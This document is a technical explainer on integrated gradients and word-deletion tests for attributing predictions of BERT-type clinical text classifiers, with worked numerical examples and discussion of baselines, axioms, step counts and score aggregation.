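# Integrated gradients and deletion tests for word importance in clinical text classifiers

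## Clinical text classifiers and the question of which words mattered

Integrated gradients is a method for scoring how much each word of a text contributed to one output of a neural network. A deletion test removes words and measures how much that output changes. Researchers who build classifiers for clinical text use integrated gradients to show which words of a note or a radiology order led to a prediction, and some of them then delete the top-scoring words to see whether the prediction depended on them. The words with the highest scores are not always the ones whose deletion changes the prediction most.

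A text classifier assigns a text to one or more categories from a fixed list, and many hospital tasks fit this description. When a physician orders a brain MRI, a radiologist reads a few lines of symptoms and history and picks the protocol, which determines what images the scanner will take. Talebi, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the performance and explainability of fine-tuned BERT models*, trained classifiers to make that choice. Diagnosis coding matches a note to entries in the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). According to *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (2026), the list has thousands of codes, and dozens may apply to a single note. Other classifiers predict outcomes, such as death in hospital or readmission within 30 days. Classifiers can also triage patients. *A pre-trained language model approach for triaging surgical patients* compares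 how well four models identify patients whom a nurse can assess by phone before an operation.

The usual model for such work is an encoder, a transformer network that takes in the whole text at once and turns it into vectors of numbers. The best known is BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers), and its medical versions include BioBERT and ClinicalBERT. Encoders are still used for clinical text alongside generative models, largely because they take little computing power to run, and new ones still appear, such as the model described in *BioClinical ModernBERT* (Sounack, Davis and colleagues, 2025). The evidence on their relative accuracy is mixed. *CliniBench* (Grundmann, Frick and colleagues, 2025) found that the best task-trained encoders predicted discharge diagnoses more accurately than twelve open-weight generative models, which are now old. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu,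 Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, with no training on the task, predicted hospital deaths from admission notes more accurately than the best task-trained encoder.

### From a radiology order to a prediction

An invented order for a brain MRI reads "58F hx breast ca, new headache, rule out mets". The patient is a 58-year-old woman with a history of breast cancer and a new headache, and the physician wants to know whether the cancer has spread to her brain ("mets" is short for metastases). A BERT-type classifier has to choose a protocol from a list that includes metastases, stroke and seizure.

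The first step splits the order into tokens, the units the model works with. BERT has a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. Depending on the vocabulary, a common word such as "headache" may be a single token, while shorthand such as "mets" may be split into "met" and "s". Scoring the whole word may then require combining the scores of both tokens. The software also adds a special classification token (CLS) at the start of the text and a separator token at the end.

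Next the model looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of 768 numbers in the standard size of BERT, and adds numbers that encode the token's position. At this stage the entry for "ca" is the same whether the physician meant cancer or calcium. Gradient methods depend on being able to change the input by tiny amounts, which is possible with the numbers in an embedding but not with the word itself.

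The embeddings then pass through a stack of attention layers, twelve in standard BERT. Each layer updates every token's vector by mixing in information from the vectors of all the other tokens, on both sides, with weights computed from the vectors themselves. After a few layers, the vector for "ca" includes information from "breast" and "mets". By the final layer, each vector combines information from many words, so we can't tell which words mattered just by looking at that layer.

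For the prediction itself the classifier uses only the final vector of the CLS token, which serves as a summary of the whole order. Call it h. For each protocol c the last layer computes a score z_c = w_c · h + b_c, where the weights w_c and the constant b_c come from training. These raw scores are the logits. They can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

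p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Logits and probabilities can give quite different impressions of the same change. The table uses made-up numbers and pretends that only three protocols exist.

| Case | Logit, metastases | Logit, stroke | Logit, seizure | Probability of metastases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsure model, full order | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 86% |
| Unsure model, one word deleted | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 69% |
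| Confident model, full order | 8.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 99.7% |
| Confident model, one word deleted | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 99.2% |

The deletion lowers the metastases logit by exactly one unit in both models. The probability falls by 17 points in the unsure model but by only half a point in the confident one, so someone looking only at the confident model's probabilities would conclude that the word hardly mattered. Logits, by contrast, can overstate a word's importance. If a deletion lowers all three logits by one unit, the probabilities don't change, and the fall in the metastases logit doesn't affect the choice of protocol. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) mention this as an argument for starting from probabilities, which carry information about one class relative to the others.

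In diagnosis coding, several codes can be right at once, so the classifier usually applies a separate sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), to each logit z, and the probabilities of different codes need not sum to 1. Each explanation must be for a specific code, because the words that support a diabetes code may be unrelated to those that support a hip fracture code in the same note.

Note length also limits which words can matter, because most BERT-type encoders accept no more than 512 tokens. The admission notes in Grundmann and colleagues' benchmark average between 625 and 688 tokens, and the team kept only the first 512 for encoders with that limit. Words after the cut cannot have influenced the prediction, however important they are to the patient. The newer encoder from Sounack and colleagues accepts 8,192 tokens, enough for a whole clinical note in most cases.

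### What people want word scores for

The model learns all the weights in this chain from data, in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to fill in hidden words in a large body of text. In fine-tuning, it learns from labelled examples, here past orders together with the protocols that radiologists chose. Neither stage restricts the model to medically sensible reasons, so it can use any regularity in the hospital's records that helps to predict the label.

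A regularity that fails outside the training data is a shortcut, and finding shortcuts is probably the best reason to want word scores. Bastings and colleagues describe classifiers of film reviews that learned to ignore most of a review whenever it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". They also cite medical imaging models that heat-maps showed were relying on doctors' marks or tags in the picture. Such a model can do very well on test data from the same source, because those data contain the same marks, so high accuracy there does not rule out a shortcut.

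Word scores can also help explain a single mistake. If the classifier sends our patient for a stroke protocol, a developer would want to know whether "headache" led to that decision or "mets" had too little effect. Clinicians can use the scores too. The Alan Turing Institute's guide page *Feature Attribution with Integrated Gradients in NLP* describes a system that predicts patient risk from doctors' notes, where clinicians look at the scores to see whether the model uses relevant symptoms. The page cautions that the scores cannot by themselves separate a spurious correlation from a meaningful one. A high score for "headache" describes the classifier's behavior, so someone with medical knowledge still has to judge whether the word should count.

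Such a score is called an attribution, a signed number for how much one token or word contributes to one output. For the metastases logit of the invented order, a method might give "mets" +1.4, "breast" +0.6 and "new" −0.1, where the minus sign means that "new" lowered the logit. But "contribution" has no single agreed meaning. Bastings and colleagues show four common attribution methods applied to one BERT model and one film review. One method gives the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two give it the lowest, and integrated gradients puts it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model associated particular people's names with a label could not tell from these scores whether the example supports the suspicion.

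### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that people easily confuse when they look at highlighted text. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, which for a clinical classifier means roughly how well it matches what a doctor would point to. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction.

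An explanation can be plausible to a clinician without being faithful to the model, and the reverse. Suppose one cancer clinic sends nearly all of a hospital's orders for metastasis scans, and its order template always contains the words "rule out". A classifier trained there could do well by relying on "rule" alone. If it does, and an attribution method highlights "breast ca" and "mets" in our order, a radiologist would find the explanation plausible. But it would be unfaithful, because the classifier would still predict metastases if we replaced the cancer history with a sudden facial droop and kept "rule out". A method that highlighted "rule" would look broken to the same radiologist, even though it would correctly identify the word the classifier uses.

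When Talebi and colleagues compared their model's top words with a radiologist's, the model's words for brain-mass scans included "rule" and "date". The team attributed this to bias, which may well be correct. But a word's oddness is evidence only against the plausibility of its score, and a separate test is needed to show whether the model used the word.

Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Better user decisions are also weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions by learning to distrust predictions explained by punctuation, even though the highlights would be unrelated to how the model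 works. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a plausible but unfaithful explanation shown to someone with power over another person, such as a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A doctor who sees "mets" highlighted in a note is in much the same position.

They also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than the computation it summarises, so it loses something, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to establish whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

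### Integrated gradients and erasure

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan at Google introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) to fix a flaw in a simpler method, which scores an input by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that input changes. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the simpler method gives the input a score of zero, even though raising it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from an uninformative baseline input to the real one, so it includes the rise. For text, they used an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. The attributions sum to the difference between the output on the text and the output on the baseline, a property called completeness. In one of their first tests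 on text, they applied the method to a model that sorted questions by the kind of answer they call for. The scores showed that the model sensibly treated "how many" as a sign of a numeric answer, but also relied on a shortcut, treating "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no answer.

Erasure is slightly older. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) proposed removing part of a network's input or internal representation, such as a word or one dimension of a word's vector, and recording how much the log-likelihood of the correct label changes. In their three sentiment classifiers for film reviews, "masterpiece" and "dreadful" were both among the ten most important words. Some words had negative scores, meaning the model did better without them. One was "skip", in a favourable review that told people to skip work and see the film. Li and colleagues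 also trained a second model to search for the smallest set of words whose removal flips the decision. Measuring changes for the correct label suits the study of errors, but explaining the prediction a classifier actually made, right or wrong, requires tracking the output for the predicted class.

Deletion therefore has two uses. It is an attribution method, since the change in output when a word is removed can serve as that word's score, and it is a test of scores from other methods. The second use follows from Jacovi and Goldberg's description of a heat-map as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others. If the claim is true, erasing the top-ranked parts should change the model's decision.

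### When the prediction does not move

Suppose integrated gradients gives "mets" the highest score of any word in the order, but deleting the word leaves the probability of the metastases protocol at 99%. The question is then whether the score or the deletion test is wrong.

The highlight may be wrong, as at the hospital where the model relied only on "rule". It is also possible that "mets" contributed but "breast ca" and "headache" are enough without it, in which case the deletion shows only that the model didn't need the word. The shortened order also ends in "rule out" with no condition after it. If the training data contained no orders like that, the model's output for it may be a poor guide to how the model processed the original.

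Sundararajan and colleagues had met this last difficulty with images, where altering the top-scoring pixels may lower the output simply because the network has never seen such a picture. They could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of altering the data from those of a badly behaved model or a bad attribution method, so they turned to axioms, formal properties that any good method should have. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others have found counterexamples to the 2017 claims that integrated gradients is the only method with the required properties, and they offer four repaired sets of axioms. But even a sound proof concerns the method in general, so a radiologist who doubts the highlight on one order still has to test it on that classifier.

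## Computing integrated gradients for a clinical note

Integrated gradients builds on the gradient, so it helps to begin with a case where the gradient alone gives a misleading answer. Take a note with three words of interest: "metastases", the shorthand "mets" a few lines further down, and "headache". Let x1, x2 and x3 equal 1 when the corresponding word is present and 0 when it is absent, and suppose that the output for the metastases protocol is

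F = 0.9 × (1 − (1 − x1)(1 − x2)) + 0.1 × x3

The part in the outer brackets is 1 when either cancer word is present, and adding the other doesn't change it. "Headache" adds 0.1 to F regardless of which other words are present. F is 1 with all three words and 0 with none.

### Where the plain gradient fails

The gradients of F for the three inputs are

∂F/∂x1 = 0.9 × (1 − x2)
∂F/∂x2 = 0.9 × (1 − x1)
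∂F/∂x3 = 0.1

At the note itself, where all three inputs equal 1, the gradients are 0, 0 and 0.1. A developer who ranked words by gradient would conclude that the model chose a cancer protocol because of the headache. The gradient correctly describes tiny changes, since slightly weakening "metastases" while "mets" is fully present makes no difference to F. But it doesn't show how the output rose to 1. Multiplying each gradient by its input, a common variant, doesn't help because the zeros remain zero.

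Probabilities near 100% also shrink the gradient, because a softmax probability p changes with its own logit at a rate of only p(1 − p). This shrinks the gradients of all the words together, so it distorts their ranking less than redundant wording does.

### The formula

The remedy is to collect gradients all the way from the baseline input to the note. For one input number i, Sundararajan and colleagues define

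IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here x is the real input and x′ is the baseline input. The number α runs from 0 to 1 and gives the position on the straight line between them, so x′ + α(x − x′) is the baseline at α = 0, the note at α = 1 and a blend in between. Because α covers a range of length 1, the integral is the average gradient over the path. The factor in front, x_i − x′_i, is how far this input moved. Multiplying the two gives an amount of output, much as multiplying average speed by hours gives kilometres.

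A word such as "mets" cannot be partly present, so the method interpolates between its embedding and a baseline embedding. For a BERT-type classifier, x is a table with one row per token and 768 columns, and the formula gives a score for every cell. Most points on the path match no real text, so the method takes most of its gradients at inputs unlike anything in the training data.

The software adds up the 768 scores in each token's row to get one score per token. By the chain rule, this sum equals the result of using a single variable to move the whole row from the baseline embedding to the real one, then integrating the gradient with respect to that variable. The inputs x1, x2 and x3 in the example are variables of this kind.

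### The calculation step by step

1. Choose the output to explain, such as the logit of one protocol or the probability of one diagnosis code.
2. Look up the embeddings of the note and make a baseline table of the same shape. All zeros is a common choice, and the choice affects the scores.
3. Pick a number of steps m and compute the m blended tables x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1 to m.
4. Run the model on each table, then run backpropagation from the chosen output to get the gradient for every cell.
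5. Average the m gradients cell by cell.
6. Multiply each average by the difference between the note and the baseline in that cell.
7. Add up each row, then add the scores of tokens that belong to one word, such as "met" and "s".
8. Compare the total of all scores with F(x) − F(x′).

A token with the same embedding in the input and the baseline scores exactly zero, because integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues used this property in a translation model by zeroing the baseline embeddings of every token except the start and end markers. The corresponding tokens in BERT are CLS and the separator. If the baseline zeroes those as well, they receive part of the total attribution, and the scores of the visible words no longer add up to the change in output.

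The addition in step 7 can be extended to whole sentences. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) add token scores into sentence scores, on the grounds that the token scores already sum to the output. The reverse problem arises when one embedding holds two facts. In *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026) trained a BERT-style model on coded patient histories, where the embedding of a laboratory test is the sum of a vector for the test and a vector for the percentile of its result. They ran integrated gradients on the combined embedding, so a high score may reflect the doctor's decision to order the test, the result, or both.

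Kemp, Rajkomar and Dai (2019), in *Improved hierarchical patient classification with language model pretraining over clinical notes*, applied integrated gradients to free text from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. Their classifier was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, and they used a zero baseline and 20 steps. For clarity, they ran a notes-only model on one discharge summary at a time, without the rest of the patient's record. In the summaries they show, the scores concentrate on the diagnosis that follows the words "discharge diagnoses". The same diagnosis gets little weight where it appears elsewhere in each text, for instance in a statement that the patient has no family history of diabetes. A simpler model that ignored word order spread its scores over key words throughout the note. The pattern makes medical sense, but the team judged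 only a handful of examples by eye, so it is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

### The three-word note worked through

With (0, 0, 0) as the baseline, the point at α has all three inputs equal to α. The gradient for "metastases" there is 0.9 × (1 − α). It starts at 0.9, when neither cancer word is present and a little of either raises the output quickly, and falls to 0 at the full note. Its integral is

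∫₀¹ 0.9 × (1 − α) dα = 0.9 × (1 − ½) = 0.45

The distance moved is 1, so "metastases" scores 0.45. "Mets" has the same gradient and score. The gradient for "headache" is 0.1 everywhere, so it scores 0.10. The three scores sum to 1, the difference in the model's output between the note and the baseline.

We can't integrate a real network's gradients by hand, so the software uses the sum in step 5. With four terms in the sum, it evaluates the gradient for "metastases" at α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and gets 0.675, 0.45, 0.225 and 0. The average is 0.3375, well below the exact value of 0.45.

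| Steps (m) | "metastases" and "mets", each | "headache" | Sum of all three | Shortfall from 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.3375 | 0.10 | 0.775 | 0.225 |
| 20 | 0.4275 | 0.10 | 0.955 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.441 | 0.10 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 300 | 0.4485 | 0.10 | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| Exact integral | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |

With a single step, the method is just the gradient at the note times the input, and "headache" again gets the highest score. With m steps, for m greater than 1, the result falls short by 0.9/m because the gradient is always taken at the far end of each interval, where it is lowest. Taking it at the midpoint instead gives exactly 0.45 with only four steps, because the gradient in this example falls linearly. Gradients in a real classifier are less regular, but midpoints usually still help.

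### What the axioms rule out

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the method from axioms, and each of them excludes some way of scoring words.

Sensitivity requires that if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this requirement wherever the output has levelled off. A companion axiom requires a score of zero for any feature the function does not depend on, which excludes methods that highlight words that don't affect the model's output.

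Implementation invariance requires that two networks with identical outputs on every possible input get identical attribution scores. The cancer term in the example can also be written as 0.9 × (x1 + x2 − x1x2), and a network built from that expression should get the same explanation. Two earlier methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, break this axiom because they pass the output score back through the layers by their own rules. Two classifiers trained from different random starting points may agree on every note in a test set and still be different functions, so the axiom allows their scores to differ. Zafar and colleagues cite earlier work in which such pairs ranked the words differently.

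Because of completeness, a score of 0.45 means 0.45 units of output relative to the baseline. In the example, the scores from gradient times input sum to 0.1 and account for almost none of the prediction. A related axiom, linearity, requires that if a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

Symmetry requires equal scores for two inputs that the function treats interchangeably if they have the same value in the note and the same value in the baseline. Suppose we first raise x1 from 0 to 1, then x2, then x3, and integrate the gradients along that path. "Metastases" gets 0.9, "mets" gets 0 and "headache" gets 0.1. These scores are complete, but the two cancer words get different scores only because we raised x1 before x2.

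The Shapley value, the basis of the popular SHAP method, averages over all such orders, so no single order determines the scores. It gives the same scores as integrated gradients in the example, but the two methods can differ. For the function min(x1, x2), with x1 = 1, x2 = 3 and a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that a preference between these answers is "somewhat subjective".

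### The uniqueness claims and their correction

A path method integrates gradients along a path, not necessarily straight, from the baseline to the input. The 2017 paper made two claims about path methods that turned out to be false as stated. The first was that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity and completeness and give irrelevant inputs a score of zero. The second was that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

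Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, traced the error in the claim about path methods to an economics theorem about dividing a project's cost among its participants. The theorem assumes that extra demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. Classifiers satisfy neither assumption, since a word like "no" before "metastases" can lower the output and needs a negative score. Once negative scores are possible, methods whose paths double back also satisfy the axioms. Such a path can give a word a negative score even when no word ever lowers the output. Lundstrom and colleagues excluded these paths with a further axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that no score may be negative if the output never falls as the inputs move from their baseline values to their real ones. The remaining methods are those whose paths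 never turn back, and averages of such methods. They include integrated gradients and the Shapley value.

*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) gives the counterexample on symmetry. The axiom only restricts pairs of inputs that have equal values in the note and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas therefore defined a rule whose path is straight for matching inputs and generally curved for the rest, and it also satisfies the axiom. They called the example artificial and saw no reason to give up straight lines. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later added the requirement that scores stay the same when an input changes units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among methods that use a single path that never turns back, only integrated gradients meets both requirements. They still doubt that any one attribution method is best for every purpose.

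The dispute matters less than it may seem for clinical text, because symmetry rarely applies. "Metastases" and "mets" got equal scores above because each was a single number that went from 0 to 1. In BERT they have different embeddings, and no axiom guarantees them equal scores, even if the model has learned that they mean the same thing.

### No axiom is about deletion

None of these axioms implies that deleting a high-scoring word changes the output. In the example, "mets" scores 0.45, but F stays at 1 without it.

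Integrated gradients gives the scores 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 for the original F and for two other functions. In 0.45x1 + 0.45x2 + 0.1x3, the cancer words contribute independently, and in 0.9x1x2 + 0.1x3, the model needs both of them. Removing "mets" lowers the output by 0 in the original, by 0.45 in the independent version and by 0.9 when both words are needed. The three functions differ only in how the cancer words interact, and Sundararajan and colleagues said that their method does not address interactions between inputs.

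Sensitivity is the axiom closest to a guarantee about deletion. If the baseline were the same note with only the embedding of "mets" blanked out, then by completeness the score of "mets" would equal the change in output from blanking it. But that would require a separate baseline for every word. With one baseline for the whole note, completeness guarantees only that the scores sum to the change in output from blanking everything.

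*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a more general result about methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. For any moderately rich class of models, a user can't conclude from the scores alone that she can predict the model's response to a changed input better than by random guessing. The same holds for using the scores to spot spurious features. Trusting the scores therefore requires extra assumptions about the model or the data, or a direct test, though the theorems don't show that the scores mislead on any particular hospital's classifier.

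### How many steps are enough

The comparison in step 8 is the standard check on the numerical sum. The difference between the total of the scores and F(x) − F(x′) is called the completeness gap, and some software reports it as the convergence delta. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) includes a short proof that this gap equals the numerical error in the integral along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the gap within 5%, and they advise raising m if it is larger. In the three-word example, the gap is just within 5% at 20 steps.

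The number of steps needed depends on how fast the gradient changes along the path. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error, which is the sum over all steps of half the gradient's rate of change times the square of the step length. For "metastases" the gradient changes at a rate of 0.9, so the bound for four steps is 4 × ½ × 0.9 × (¼)² = 0.1125, which equals the difference between the four-step estimate of 0.3375 and the exact value of 0.45.

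Published step counts vary accordingly. *LIG* (2026), which applies integrated gradients inside the layers of BERT, typically uses 32 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 for their translation model, which they called highly nonlinear. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine step counts between 100 and 1,500 on generative language models. It settled on 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral and 1,000 for Qwen, whose gap varied more and closed more slowly. A clinical team can't safely copy any of these numbers and should measure the gap on its own notes.

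The number of steps can also vary between calculations. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 of its 128 baseline inputs and 2,048 for the other five. This took about 28% of the gradient evaluations needed to use 2,048 points for every input. Nobody ran that version, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

A small gap does not guarantee accurate word scores, because errors in different words can cancel. For example, suppose the function is x1 − x1²/2 + x2²/2, with both inputs at 1 and a zero baseline. Along the path, the gradient for x1 falls from 1 to 0 while the gradient for x2 rises from 0 to 1, so each input should score 0.5. A single step that evaluates the gradient only at the note scores them 0 and 1. These scores sum to 1, so the gap is zero, but they rank x2 above x1 when the two should tie.

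*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) checks the rankings separately from the total. It scores 16,384 routes through an image network on 1,012 pictures. The total was already within 1% at the smallest step counts, and by 64 steps the list of top routes overlapped by more than 0.9 with the list at 512 steps for the vast majority of pictures. The equivalent check for a clinical note is to double the number of steps, m, and see whether the top words stay the same. The gap in the total is also worth checking in absolute terms, because if the outputs on the baseline and the note are close, even a tiny error is a large percentage of the difference between them.

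### What it costs

Each step takes a forward pass, which computes the output from the input, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients and takes roughly twice as long. Fifty steps therefore take about as long as 150 forward passes. Single-word deletion takes one forward pass per word, plus one for the full text. The nine-word MRI order in the previous section needs ten passes, so deletion is much faster. A note that fills BERT's 512-token window may need several hundred, so integrated gradients is usually faster for notes of that length.

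Du and colleagues chose integrated gradients over deletion because their patient histories can span years, and the number of steps in integrated gradients doesn't grow with the length of the input. Each step takes longer on a longer input, but so does each deletion.

One forward pass gives the probabilities of all the diagnosis codes, so a single round of deletions yields word scores for every code. Integrated gradients needs a separate set of backward passes for each code, so explaining a note with twenty codes takes nearly twenty times as much computation as explaining a note with one. Deletion needs only the model's predictions, while integrated gradients also needs access to its internal gradients, which a hospital may not have if it uses a vendor's classifier through an interface that returns only predictions.

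## Choices that change the word scores

Two developers can run integrated gradients on the same classifier and the same note and get different top words, because each has to choose a baseline input, an output to explain, and a way to combine the 768 scores per token into one score per word. Some of these choices only change the size of the scores, but others can reverse the sign of a word's score or remove the word from the results.

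### The baseline input

The baseline input should represent a note without information, but BERT has no token with that meaning. Teams usually use zero vectors, but they also use the embedding of the padding token (PAD), which software adds to short texts to make them the same length, or of the mask token (MASK), which hides words during pretraining. PyHealth, a software library for clinical prediction models, defaults to the unknown token, which replaces anything outside the vocabulary. Another option is the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary.

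None of the four baselines, MASK, PAD, the zero vector and the unknown token, is clearly neutral. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues for MASK because the model has learned to treat it as a gap that any word could fill. PAD gets no such training, so its embedding may lie close to a real word's, and so may the zero vector. But pretraining masks only a small share of the words in a text, so a note made up entirely of MASK tokens is also unfamiliar to the model. The unknown token normally marks a word that is present but unrecognised, rather than a missing word.

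Each score is relative to the model's output on the baseline input, which is seldom zero or neutral. A softmax classifier has to divide 100% among its protocols even when the order is blank. If it gives the metastases protocol 60% on the baseline input and 90% on the real order, the word scores account for only the 30-percentage-point difference.

The baseline can also change the sign of a word's score. Suppose a model adds a fixed amount to the metastases logit for each word, 1.2 for "mets" and 0.1 for "headache". With a baseline of zero vectors, which add nothing, the words score 1.2 and 0.1. With a baseline token that adds 0.8 in each position, the same model gives them scores of 0.4 and −0.7, so "headache" now counts against metastases and has the larger absolute score. Both sets of scores are complete. The second set adds up to −0.3 because the output is 1.3 on the order and 1.6 on the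 baseline.

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) compared four baselines on a model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the capacity to set goals and reach them. The model is based on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. The texts were tweets, sentences from film reviews and sentences from women's accounts of verbal abuse. The baselines used zeros, MASK, PAD or the average embedding, and left the CLS and separator tokens unchanged so that they scored zero. The team measured comprehensiveness, the change in output after removing the top-ranked words (higher is better), and sufficiency, the change after keeping only those words (lower is better).

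The four baselines differed only slightly, but MASK did worst on both measures, and the other three were about equal. The team chose zeros because the model's output on that baseline was closest to zero at almost every text length. With PAD and the average embedding, the output settled at a high level on longer texts, which would be a concern for clinical notes. MASK had the smallest completeness gap despite doing worst, so a small gap is not evidence of a good baseline.

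In Enguehard's tests on film reviews, by contrast, plain integrated gradients did much better with MASK than with PAD. The studies used different models and tasks, and a deletion test may favour a baseline that resembles its way of removing words. Neither study used clinical notes, so the best baseline for them is still unknown. Zeros are a reasonable start if the team also runs the model on the baseline input alone, where a high probability for the explained class is a warning sign. Repeating the calculation with a second baseline shows which top words depend on the choice of baseline.

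### Which output to explain

For a softmax classifier, the gradient of the probability p_c of class c combines the gradients of all the logits:

∂p_c/∂x = p_c × (∂z_c/∂x − Σ_k p_k × ∂z_k/∂x)

The bracket compares the logit of class c with the weighted average of all the logits. A word that raises every logit equally therefore gets a positive score if we explain the logit and a zero score if we explain the probability. The expression is close to zero wherever p_c is near 0 or 1, so most of a probability score comes from the part of the path where the prediction is changing. If the probability jumps between α = 0.2 and α = 0.3, about five of 50 steps determine nearly all the scores. A completeness gap that closes slowly as we add steps can be a sign of this.

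A developer can avoid both problems by computing word scores for the difference between two logits, such as metastases minus stroke. These scores explain more specifically why the model scored one protocol above the other. The difference leaves out anything that raises both logits equally, and it doesn't flatten out as the model becomes confident. Because integrated gradients is linear, each word's score is its metastases score minus its stroke score.

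Tools and studies differ in which model output they explain. PyHealth explains the logit of the predicted class unless the user specifies another class. Fan, Liang and colleagues (2026) explained a probability in *Multimodal Prediction of Renal Tumor Malignancy From Radiology Reports*. Their model combines the text of CT reports with other patient data to predict whether a kidney tumour is malignant.

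The choice between explaining the predicted class and the true class matters only when the model is wrong, but those are often the notes that people most want to understand. Popescu, Roitero and Della Mea (2026), in *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability*, studied a model that picks the underlying cause of death from the conditions on a death certificate. They show word scores for three correct predictions and three errors. In one error, the true cause has a positive score, while the condition the model chose has only a slightly positive one. They call this a mismatch between the scores and the prediction. It would be unsurprising if the scores were computed for the true cause, but the article doesn't state which cause was used. Computing scores for both causes would have separated the evidence for the wrong answer from the evidence for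 the right one.

### Keeping or losing the sign

A token's 768 scores are normally added up with their signs kept. Some teams add up the absolute values instead, or take the norm (the square root of the sum of squares). The made-up example below uses three dimensions to show how much this choice matters.

| Token | Scores in the three dimensions | Signed sum | Absolute sum | Norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
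| "mets" | +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| "no" | −0.2, −0.1, −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| "the" | +0.5, −0.4, −0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

With the signed sum, "mets" supports the prediction, "no" opposes it, and "the" has no net effect. The absolute sum and the norm both rank "the" first and "mets" last. Only the signed sum keeps completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the change in output, because it lets the positive and negative parts of each token cancel.

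Fan and colleagues added up the absolute values of each word's scores across dimensions. They report that "greater", "irregularly" and "huge" had the highest totals, and describe larger values as stronger positive contributions to the prediction of malignancy. But the absolute values don't show which class a word favours. The probabilities of malignant and benign add up to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. In every dimension, a word's score for benign is therefore minus its score for malignant, and the absolute values are identical, so ranking the words for benign would give the same list. One report they show describes "unchanged" and "simple" cysts, and they highlight both words. The model correctly predicted benign for that report, and the two words may well have contributed to that prediction.

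Absolute values help find words that matter in either direction, as long as the team takes them after the signed sum. Aghababaei and colleagues ranked words this way for their deletion tests, which measured the size of the change in output, whether up or down. For display, however, they set to zero any score with the opposite sign to the overall prediction, because readers might find it confusing. In a clinical note, this would hide the evidence against the prediction, such as a "no" before "metastases". If every word score in a study is positive, someone has probably removed the signs.

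### Words in pieces

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Prognostic Evaluation Precision of Hospital Outcomes for Heart Failure*, predicted in-hospital deaths from admission notes and other patient data. Their model's tokenizer splits "extubated" (taken off a breathing tube) into "ex", "##tub" and "##ated", where "##" marks the continuation of a word. They ranked the pieces separately after excluding tokens of one or two characters. This exclusion would drop "ex" and leave two fragments that mean little to a clinician.

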